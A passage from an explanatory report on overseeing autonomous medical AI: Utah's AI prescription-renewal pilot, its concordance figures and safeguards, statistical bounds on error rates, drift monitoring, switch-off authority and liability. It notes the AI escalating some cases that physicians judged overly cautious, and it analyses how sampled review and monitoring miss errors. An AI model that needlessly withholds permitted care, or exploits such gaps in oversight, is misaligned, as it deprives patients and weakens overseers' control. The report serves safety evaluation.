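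### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. They come as percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small without giving a number. The last column below shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 250 requests:

| Result | Share | Out of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
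| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% | 70 |
| Physician agreed that it should | 69% of those | 48 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when the first physician disagreed with a recommended renewal, they did so because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine.

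The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physicians seem to have reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed. Their opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 164 renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but this is hard to assess without second reviews of those 164 renewals.

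The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may have judged fairly, but the company needs good results to move to the next phase. The state has begun an independent review, but its findings are not yet public.

The available safety reports are reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a physician, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

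Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state as calling the AI's caution "appropriate and welcome". The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients some unnecessary appointments, but the reviews so far would then have covered a more cautious system than the one in use.

### Why agreement doesn't prove safety

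The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical board in June to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It argued that concordance, the rate at which the AI and physicians reach the same decision, doesn't establish safety by itself. It wants evaluations to check for missed clinical problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results for disadvantaged patients.

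The objection is sound, partly because most renewals are safe. In the earlier example, software that approved every renewal would agree with a perfect doctor 99% of the time.

The AI and the physician can also make the same mistake. Utah's reviewers judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about dizziness, the physician wouldn't know about it either. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a similar point from Alan Smith, the board's chair, about patients who leave things out of their history. Automation bias could raise agreement further, since the physicians were reviewing a recommendation rather than deciding independently.

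Disagreement doesn't prove the AI was wrong either, since two careful doctors may differ over whether a patient needs a blood test first. To find out whether patients are better or worse off, researchers would have to follow them and count adverse reactions, hospital admissions and missed doses. They would also need a comparison group, because people who choose to renew through a chatbot may be healthier or more organised than those who don't.

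Suppose one patient in 1,000 normally suffers serious harm after a renewal, and the AI doubles that to two. A randomised trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So it makes sense to start with concordance, which can be measured within days, but a high concordance rate is a weak reason to stop reviewing renewals.

### The call for suspension

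The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and interactions. Without this reassessment, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call.

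The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It adds that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. Doctronic defended the pilot in similar terms in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

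This is a good argument against suspending phase one, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without a doctor's assessment, which would begin in phase two. The state's answer for that stage depends on the results of phase one and on the other safeguards being adequate.

The protest changed how the state reviews pilots. The board ratified its letter unanimously in May, and a working group of its members now discusses new proposals with the AI office. Outside evaluators will also examine future proposals.

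Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, discusses the pilot's safeguards in her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she also warns of "scope creep": once people have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it received at first. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left off the first list for safety.

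### Health records and blood thinners

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show a failing kidney test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered three responses:

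- **Require it.** The AI could renew only after retrieving the record, or after the patient had a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other by the second visit and record the reasons of patients who declined.
- **Leave the pilot unchanged.**

The office chose encouragement over a strict rule. It argued that ordinary renewals often involve no more information, since covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. A strict rule might exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of the state's adults by one estimate.

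The comparison with ordinary care is reasonable, but an emergency refill is a stopgap, while the AI may renew a drug for 90 days at a time. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The strict option would have admitted people without a regular doctor after one free video appointment, so it might have excluded fewer patients than the office feared.

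The office also relied on the drug list, which it described as already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors usually adjust using blood tests, and the same memorandum proposes blood tests for several other drugs on it:

| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove them from the list |
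| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and invasive procedures; send any "yes" to a physician; require current blood tests; schedule a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
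| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns about flecainide, and the early concordance figures would probably not have revealed the problem. If two of the first 250 patients had taken flecainide and both had done well, that result would still have been compatible with an error rate as high as 78% for that drug.

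### Acne creams and other pilots

Utah has since approved several other clinical pilots. Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce contrasts this specialised service with Doctronic's broader one. August AI's pilot is also for refills. Expect Fitness is allowed to use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment. In slides for the medical board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

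The biggest change is that an AI may now start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved Nolla Health's system for writing first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is harder than a renewal because it requires a diagnosis. But the Nolla system may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, not tablets, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so this pilot may be safer than the renewal pilot even though the AI's task is harder.

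Its stages are also stricter than Doctronic's:

1. Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. To reach this stage, the AI and the physicians must agree in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not have missed any case that its rules should have blocked, across hundreds of cases.
3. Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

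A fixed pass mark is useful only if the rules for counting are also fixed. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's verdict counted (91%), but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). An agreement should set the counting rules before anyone has seen the results.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

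(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For large *n*, it is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound | Possible serious errors per 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
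| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But finding no serious errors in phase one would still be consistent with 12 among the next 1,000 renewals, and in phase two those would reach patients before a physician saw them. To support a claim of fewer than one serious error in 10,000, physicians would need to review 30,000 renewals and find no serious errors. If they reviewed 10% of renewals after the first 1,250, they would reach that total only after the AI had issued another 287,500.

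A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one such error in 1,250 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.38%.

Utah's phases provide less evidence than the table suggests because the agreement counts patients rather than renewals. If the AI escalates 28% of requests, 250 patients with one request each produce only about 180 renewals. With no serious errors among those, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 1.7%.

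The newer rule avoids this problem by counting filled prescriptions, but it makes the cases less independent. Doctronic says many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the 250 prescriptions come from 100 patients, the AI has worked from only 100 medical histories, and one unusual patient could lead to several errors.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a share *s* of the serious ones, the bound becomes:

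p ≈ 3/(s·n)

If review catches 60% of errors, as in the earlier example, finding none in 250 renewals would show only that the true error rate is probably below 2%.

The bound applies only to the system and patients in the test. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious or adds new drugs, the old cases are weaker evidence about the new system, and the count for the affected drugs should arguably restart.

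### How much work remains

If the AI continues to escalate 28% of requests, and physicians sample 5–10% of the other 72%, they will see about 32–35% of all cases. Most of that work comes from escalations, so doubling the sample from 5% to 10% adds fewer than four cases per 100 requests. Eliminating the overly cautious escalations would save more:

| | Physicians sample 5% | Physicians sample 10% |
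|---|---|---|
| AI escalates 28% of requests | 32% of cases seen | 35% |
| AI escalates only the 19% that physicians thought appropriate | 23% | 27% |

A state that wants more evidence can therefore require a larger sample at little cost. Letting the company save work by escalating fewer cases would be riskier, because some of the cases the AI stopped escalating might be dangerous.

The number of cases also understates the work, because an escalated request leads to a video appointment. The earlier figures were two minutes to renew a prescription by hand and one to check the AI's version. At that rate, handling 100 requests by hand takes 200 minutes, not counting the appointments that patients need either way. If an appointment takes ten minutes, physicians in phase three would spend about 87 minutes on unnecessary appointments and four to seven on sampling, so the AI would save a little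 over half of the 200 minutes. In phase one, checking all 72 recommended renewals instead of a sample would bring the total to about 159 minutes and reduce the saving to about 41.

These times are invented. Patients may benefit even if physicians save little time, because, according to the memorandum, AI should cut some waits from weeks to minutes. But a company that planned its staffing assuming physicians would see only 5–10% of cases would have far too few physicians.

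### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No realistic pilot could include enough reviewed cases to show that serious errors are very rare just by counting them. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it can combine error counts with other evidence. British regulators have long required operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to write safety cases.

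The writer begins with a precise claim, such as "for these drugs and patients, AI renewal causes no more serious harm than ordinary renewal". The next step is to list the ways in which it could be false, and to give the safeguard and evidence for each. For a system like Doctronic's, part of the case might look like this:

| Danger | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets a drug under a false identity | Identity check, bottle photograph and Surescripts | Outside testers try to trick the system | A new trick might work |
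| The drug is too risky to renew remotely | Fixed drug list | Specialists review each drug | They may overlook one, as they did with flecainide |
| The AI misses a dangerous symptom or interaction | Eight-part assessment and escalation | Simulated patients and physicians' reviews | Simulated patients may be too easy |
| The record lacks an important test result | Required blood tests for some drugs | An audit compares renewals with full records | Some patients have no accessible record |
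| Harm appears only months later | Regular appointments with a clinician | A trial follows patients' health | Very rare harms need huge trials |

Simulation is particularly useful for rare dangers, because testers can make every test case dangerous. Suppose that 1% of eligible requests are unsafe, and that the AI correctly holds all 300 unsafe requests that testers wrote. By the 3/n rule, it probably misses fewer than 1% of unsafe requests. Since only 1% of requests are unsafe, fewer than one request in 10,000 should lead to an unsafe renewal. Reaching the same bound with real cases would take 30,000 of them without an error.

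This calculation assumes that the simulated requests are as hard to recognise as real ones and that 1% of requests are unsafe. Only real cases can test these assumptions. If physicians found three unsafe requests among the first 250 patients, the true share could be as high as about 3%, and the bound would rise to three in 10,000. Limiting the scope can lower the bound again. For example, if removing certain drugs halves the share of unsafe requests, it also halves the bound.

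In the early stages of a pilot, physicians can therefore record how often unsafe requests arrive and what makes them unsafe, as well as counting cases without errors. Testers can use each surprise to create new simulated patients. A trial can then compare patients' health under AI and ordinary renewal to check for harm that the other tests missed.

A safety case can also just confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane with a 30-year record was safe. A high concordance rate could encourage the same complacency. It would help if someone outside the company, with access to the underlying cases, tried to refute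 the argument before the state approves the next phase.

### When to bring full review back

The company and the state should agree in advance on what would return the AI to an earlier stage, because it's much harder to agree after an accident. Under Utah's rules for the acne pilot, the company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The signed Doctronic agreement lets the state terminate it at any time but doesn't name the events that would bring back full review.

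Some events should be enough on their own to bring back full review. If the AI renews a drug that isn't on its list, the safeguard meant to prevent this has failed, and nobody knows what else it might let through. A serious injury that a proper review would probably have prevented should also bring back full review, at least until investigators know the cause. A lesser problem, such as a rise in disagreements in the monthly sample, needs a numerical threshold, because some months will look bad by chance.

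A planned change should also bring back human review, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the company replaces the underlying model or lowers its threshold for escalation, physicians should review every affected renewal until there is enough evidence about the new version. For a small change, rerunning the simulations and reviewing a few hundred renewals might be enough.

Full review doesn't always have to resume for every drug. If the AI failed to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, the problem may be limited to those patients. If it misread a dose in the pharmacy record, any drug could be affected.

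All of these triggers depend on someone reporting the problem. State of Utah slides proposing a working group on medical AI list the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events among the regulatory gaps. A company that loses its autonomy after every report also has an incentive to read "severe" narrowly, so patients, pharmacists and other doctors need a way to report directly to the state.

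Returning to full review also takes staff. If physicians normally review a third of cases, they would have to review about three times as many, possibly overnight. A company without enough physicians would have to stop renewing prescriptions until it found more, and some patients would run out of tablets. Utah's emergency refills could cover many of them for 30 days if the pharmacy has their drug on file.

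## Monitoring after routine review ends

A clinician who reads every output has some chance of noticing when the AI starts making new mistakes. Once doctors read only a monthly sample, as in the last phase of Utah's renewal pilot, most errors reach patients without anyone seeing them. A system that did well in its trial can get worse after release through drift, a change in performance caused by changes in patients, data, practice or the software.

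### Why a tested system gets worse

An AI's results can change even if nobody changes the AI. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography system. The upgrade altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the AI began flagging nearly half of all women for recall, three times as many as before. The site had to set a new threshold for the new images.

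Vendors also update the AI itself. In the guidance's second case, a hospital ran the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

New equipment can have a similar effect. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built. One of them, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner because the images were larger and the slices thinner than those it was built for.

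### A cancer tool in the pandemic

In the best-known medical example, an algorithm's performance fell when practice changed during the pandemic. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses the algorithm to estimate, from 159 items in the record, the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. If the chance is at least 10%, it prompts the clinician to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 visits. Before the pandemic, the algorithm missed 41.0% of visits by patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it missed 57.5%.

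The patients had hardly changed in age, other illnesses or overall mortality, but they were having fewer blood tests. The share of visits with no preceding test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the algorithm gave those visits an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. A missing test had presumably once been a sign of good health, but in 2020 it could also mean that a sick patient was staying at home.

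Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports a smaller decline of 7 percentage points, so the size of the decline depends on the measure. Parikh told the reporter that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation a patient needed.

Drift is not inevitable, and a decline in a performance measure doesn't always mean the model has got worse. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed a score that ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The score showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. By the end of 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were later admitted or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. But the score still flagged about 48% of those who were admitted or died, almost the same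 as in 2016. Most of the fall occurred because there were fewer admissions and deaths to predict, which retraining the model would not change.

### The monitoring loop

A hospital that no longer reviews every case can look for drift in five steps:

1. **Choose a sample** of completed cases.
2. **Establish the right answer for each.** The Royal College of Radiologists prefers laboratory results or the patient's eventual outcome, and accepts a radiologist's report or a later scan as a substitute. Auditors should judge the case before they see the AI's answer, because of automation bias.
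3. **Compare the error rate with a limit** that the hospital set in advance.
4. **Investigate.** At Mayo, each failure on the new scanners looked unique until staff compared a year's worth and found the pattern in image size.
5. **Restrict or stop the system.** Mayo stopped sending that algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and kept it running on the rest.

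The threshold for triggering a review has to suit the number of cases in each audit. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example in which the AI and radiologists disagree about a collapsed lung in 8% of cases, up from 3%, which could prompt a targeted review. Chance could easily produce that rise if each audit covered only 100 cases, but with 500 in each, it would be strong evidence of a real change.

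People still review the output of all 17 algorithms in Mayo's programme, and Cook and colleagues rely on those reviewers to report results that are wrong even though the software ran normally. Automatic alerts found other problems, such as two algorithms that stopped receiving images, but they can't detect whether an outline is in the right place. A hospital that ends routine review loses the reviewers' reports, so an autonomous system would need audits to replace them.

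### Random and risk-weighted samples

Suppose an AI completes 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Half of the errors are among 500 cases that the clinic can recognise as risky, such as patients with kidney disease, and the other half are somewhere in the remaining 9,500. The clinic has time to audit 100 cases:

| Cases audited | Errors found on average |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1 |
| 100 risky cases | 10 |
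| 50 risky cases and 50 others | 5.3 |

Auditing only risky cases finds the most errors, but the clinic would learn nothing about the other 95% of its patients. It would also miss any risk nobody had thought of, including most errors the AI makes with high confidence. A random sample represents all patients but gives investigators few errors to study.

The mixed sample is usually the better choice. The clinic can't use its raw error rate of 5.3%, which is far too high, but it can weight the two halves by their share of all cases:

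overall error rate = 0.05 × rate among risky cases + 0.95 × rate among the others

In this example, that estimate is exactly as precise as the one from 100 random cases, and the clinic has five times as many errors to learn from.

### How long it takes to notice

If p₀ is the acceptable error rate and p₁ is the rate the clinic wants to detect, the number of cases it has to audit is approximately:

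n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate.

| Acceptable rate | Rate to detect | Cases to audit | Time at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | About 240 | 2–3 months |
| 1% | 2% | About 800 | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 8,000 | Nearly 7 years |

In 800 audited cases, the clinic would expect eight errors at the acceptable rate and 16 at the higher one, and would raise the alarm at about 13. Auditing that many cases takes eight months, and an AI that completes 1,000 cases a month will have made about 80 extra errors by then. If the auditors notice only 60% of errors, the clinic needs to audit about 1,300 cases, which takes 13 months.

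Protecting patients from a sudden serious failure depends on scope limits, automatic checks on each output and people reporting harm, because the calculation shows that a monthly sample can't do it. Sampling is better at finding a slow decline that would otherwise continue for years.

### Charts that add up small deviations

A clinic can look at the results before all 800 cases are in. A control chart plots each month's result against limits that it would rarely reach by chance. Mayo uses such charts to track how many times each algorithm runs. A simple chart is slow to detect an increase in rare errors. With 100 audits a month and an acceptable error rate of 1%, a typical limit would be five errors in one month. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the clinic would wait about 19 months on average for a month with at least five errors.

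A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts sooner because it carries small excesses forward. Each month the clinic adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance, here 1.5, which is halfway between the one error it expects and the two it fears. The total never goes below zero. The clinic investigates when it reaches five:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
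| Errors in 100 audits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

No single month looks alarming, but the total reaches the limit in the sixth month. On average, this chart would detect a doubled error rate in about nine months, half as long as the simple chart would take. With either chart, false alarms would be more than 20 years apart on average.

### When the right answer comes months later

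These delays apply only if an auditor can tell immediately whether the AI was right. The Pennsylvania algorithm predicts death within 180 days, so nobody can count its misses until six months after each visit. Eight months of audits would then take 14 months to produce an answer. At 1,000 cases a month, the extra errors would rise from 80 to 140. Auditing more cases each month would shorten the eight months of audits but not the six-month wait.

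Hospitals can get an earlier warning from the AI's inputs and outputs, which they can see the same day. Later in the pandemic, the Pennsylvania algorithm rated 28.2% of visits as high-risk, down from 34.7%. By the formula above, about 320 visits would be enough to detect a sudden change of that size, and the practices had that many in roughly a day. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, noticed a shift in one blood test by monitoring the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. The test had too little weight in the model for the shift to matter much.

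The Clalit case also shows the weakness of this method, because a change in the data doesn't prove that patients are getting worse decisions. A model can also get worse without a visible change in its outputs. The veterans' score flags the top tenth of the people it ranks, so it would flag a tenth of them however badly it ranked them. A hospital can use these signals to decide when to audit more cases, but it still needs the outcomes to tell whether decisions have become worse.

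### How many hospitals monitor AI

Most US hospitals say they monitor at least some of their AI. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in their record systems did some evaluation or monitoring after release in 2024, and 58% did so for most or all of their models. Another 18% didn't know. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey with a wider group of hospitals and found that 53% monitored most or all models.

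These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their AI tools. The hospitals reported on themselves, only about half replied, and looking at a dashboard once a year could count as monitoring. The tools' makers don't necessarily monitor them either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after release.

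Meanwhile, hospitals have much more AI to monitor. By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals that used AI had about nine different uses for it on average. Some started without much practice in checking it. In 2024, 28% of the hospitals that didn't consistently test or monitor their predictive models were already using generative AI.

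### What monitoring costs

Nobody has a good estimate of the financial cost. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed reports from hospitals in several countries and found no figure that another hospital could use. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, only 57% of which reported operating costs.

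There is slightly more evidence on staff time. Scientific American reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. If a hospital with nine tools spent as many hours on each, one round of audits would take about 520 hours, or a quarter of a full-time job. A large hospital can spare that much staff time. The eight to ten months may be the bigger problem, since a model could drift considerably before its audit was finished.

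Monitoring can still be worthwhile. Wang and Wang describe how UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, used dashboards and weekly reviews to monitor its AI scribe. After someone changed a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring team noticed, redesigned the template and retrained staff. Clinicians were already supposed to review these notes, so monitoring can catch problems that case-by-case review misses.

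### Why size matters

The number of audits needed depends on the error rates, not on the size of the clinic. If an audit takes five minutes, 100 audits a month take 500 minutes. A clinic whose AI writes 1,000 letters a month then spends half a minute per letter on audits (*F/N* in the earlier formula for net saving). A clinic with 100 letters a month spends five minutes per letter, because it has to audit every one. If it audited only a tenth of them, it would need almost seven years to notice that the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%.

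Large hospitals have the same difficulty with tools they rarely use. Mayo's algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, but one accounts for about 8,000 of those runs and several run only three or four times a week. Auditing 800 cases of a tool that runs four times a week would take nearly four years, so it makes sense to keep a person reviewing every case.

*Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate AI locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. A small rural clinic, which might benefit most from AI that works without a doctor's review, is least able to tell whether it still works.

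### Pooled monitoring

Clinics that use the same product can pool their audit results. If 20 small clinics each audit ten cases a month, together they reach 800 cases in four months, while one clinic alone would take nearly seven years. Pooling also prevents harm. If the error rate doubled everywhere, the 20 clinics would make about 80 extra errors in total before they detected the change from pooled results. If each relied on its own audits, they would make about 80 extra errors per clinic, or 1,600 in total.

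A vendor is well placed to pool monitoring data because it can see how its product performs at every site. Pooling is particularly good at catching a faulty update, which affects all sites at once, but much worse at catching a local problem. If one of 20 clinics buys a new scanner and the product's error rate there jumps to 10%, the pooled rate rises only from 1% to 1.45%. The vendor therefore also has to compare sites with each other, although it has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for problems.

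Regulators are starting to take on some of this work. In November 2026, the head of ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to track AI devices across hospitals over time (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. Its network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them. In Britain, the radiologists' college keeps a registry that lets hospitals find others with the same tool.

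*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers should track drift while hospitals check safety in their own workflows, but warns that separate data systems and privacy rules may limit monitoring across organisations. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that Britain, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026, and that this will help only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. That condition is far from met, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, finds that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited.

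### Who can switch it off

Finding a problem doesn't help patients unless someone has the authority to act on it. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides it into authority to override the AI in one case, to suspend it across a unit, and to judge that it is safe to restart. Staff on duty need to be able to make the first two decisions at any hour without a meeting. Restarting can wait until a committee has evidence that the fault is gone. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing accountability may be good for evaluation, but it could delay action in an emergency if each group expects another to act.

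Hospitals can reasonably let one person suspend a system on suspicion, because a late suspension can harm patients, which is worse than the staff time lost to a needless one. They can also run drills to check whether the night staff know how to switch the AI off and what happens to the cases already in its queue.

### Enough staff to take the work back

Switching off an AI system is safe only if people can do its work. In the earlier example, a referral letter took ten minutes by hand and 2.3 minutes of staff time with AI when the doctor checked one in ten. For 1,000 letters a month, that is 167 hours by hand and 38 with the AI. A clinic that shut the AI down would suddenly need about 128 more hours a month, which is most of a full-time doctor's hours. Keeping the AI and checking every letter would hardly help, because that would take 152 hours. If the clinic had already cut its staff to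 match the saving, it could not do either, and managers would be under pressure to keep running a system of doubtful reliability.

Even short failures cause delays. When Mayo's artery algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Mayo could cope because those specialists already corrected the AI's outlines every day.

There is little research on what happens when a hospital withdraws AI for good. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of staff two months after a British hospital trust withdrew a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. Some staff were relieved, others felt that clinical value had been lost, and one of the five respondents who reported on scans had come to rely on the tool. Only 40 of 187 people replied, so the survey can't show how common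 such reliance is. The paper recommends assessing the effects before withdrawal, phasing the tool out and supporting staff afterwards. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault can't phase the tool out, so hospitals need to prepare for withdrawal while the AI is still working well.

One way to prepare is to keep giving staff some of the work. If the letter-writing clinic had doctors write a random 5% of letters without the AI, it would save about six fewer hours a month. The doctors would keep practicing letter writing, which should limit the loss of skill, and the clinic would have new human-written letters to compare with the AI's.

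## Who is responsible when no one reviews the decision

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted prescription is normally responsible for it. If the dose is wrong, the patient can sue the doctor for negligence and the medical board can take disciplinary action. When no one reviews the prescription, it is much less clear whom the patient could sue. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello says the courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it to them yet.

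Under the present rules, doctors have good reason to check everything. In the earlier example, about one in 940 of the AI's renewals was unsafe. If a check takes a minute and catches 60% of unsafe renewals, a doctor spends about 26 hours checking for each one they stop. A clinic might decide that the doctor would do more good by spending those hours with other patients. But suppose one unsafe renewal in 20 leads to a claim, and the doctor loses the equivalent of 1,000 hours to work, worry and lost income. The doctor then loses an average of 50 hours per unsafe renewal, so spending 26 hours to stop one is worthwhile for them. The three physicians who read every AI-drafted report in full, though there was little to correct, may have reasoned this way.

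### From developers to doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in May 2026 that requiring clinicians to review AI results moves responsibility for safety from the companies that build AI to the doctors who use it. They describe an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's result could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to justify skipping the biopsy, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit over a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

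An experiment with mock jurors suggests this risk is real. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked them to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI's alarms even when they look wrong, although a reviewer is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

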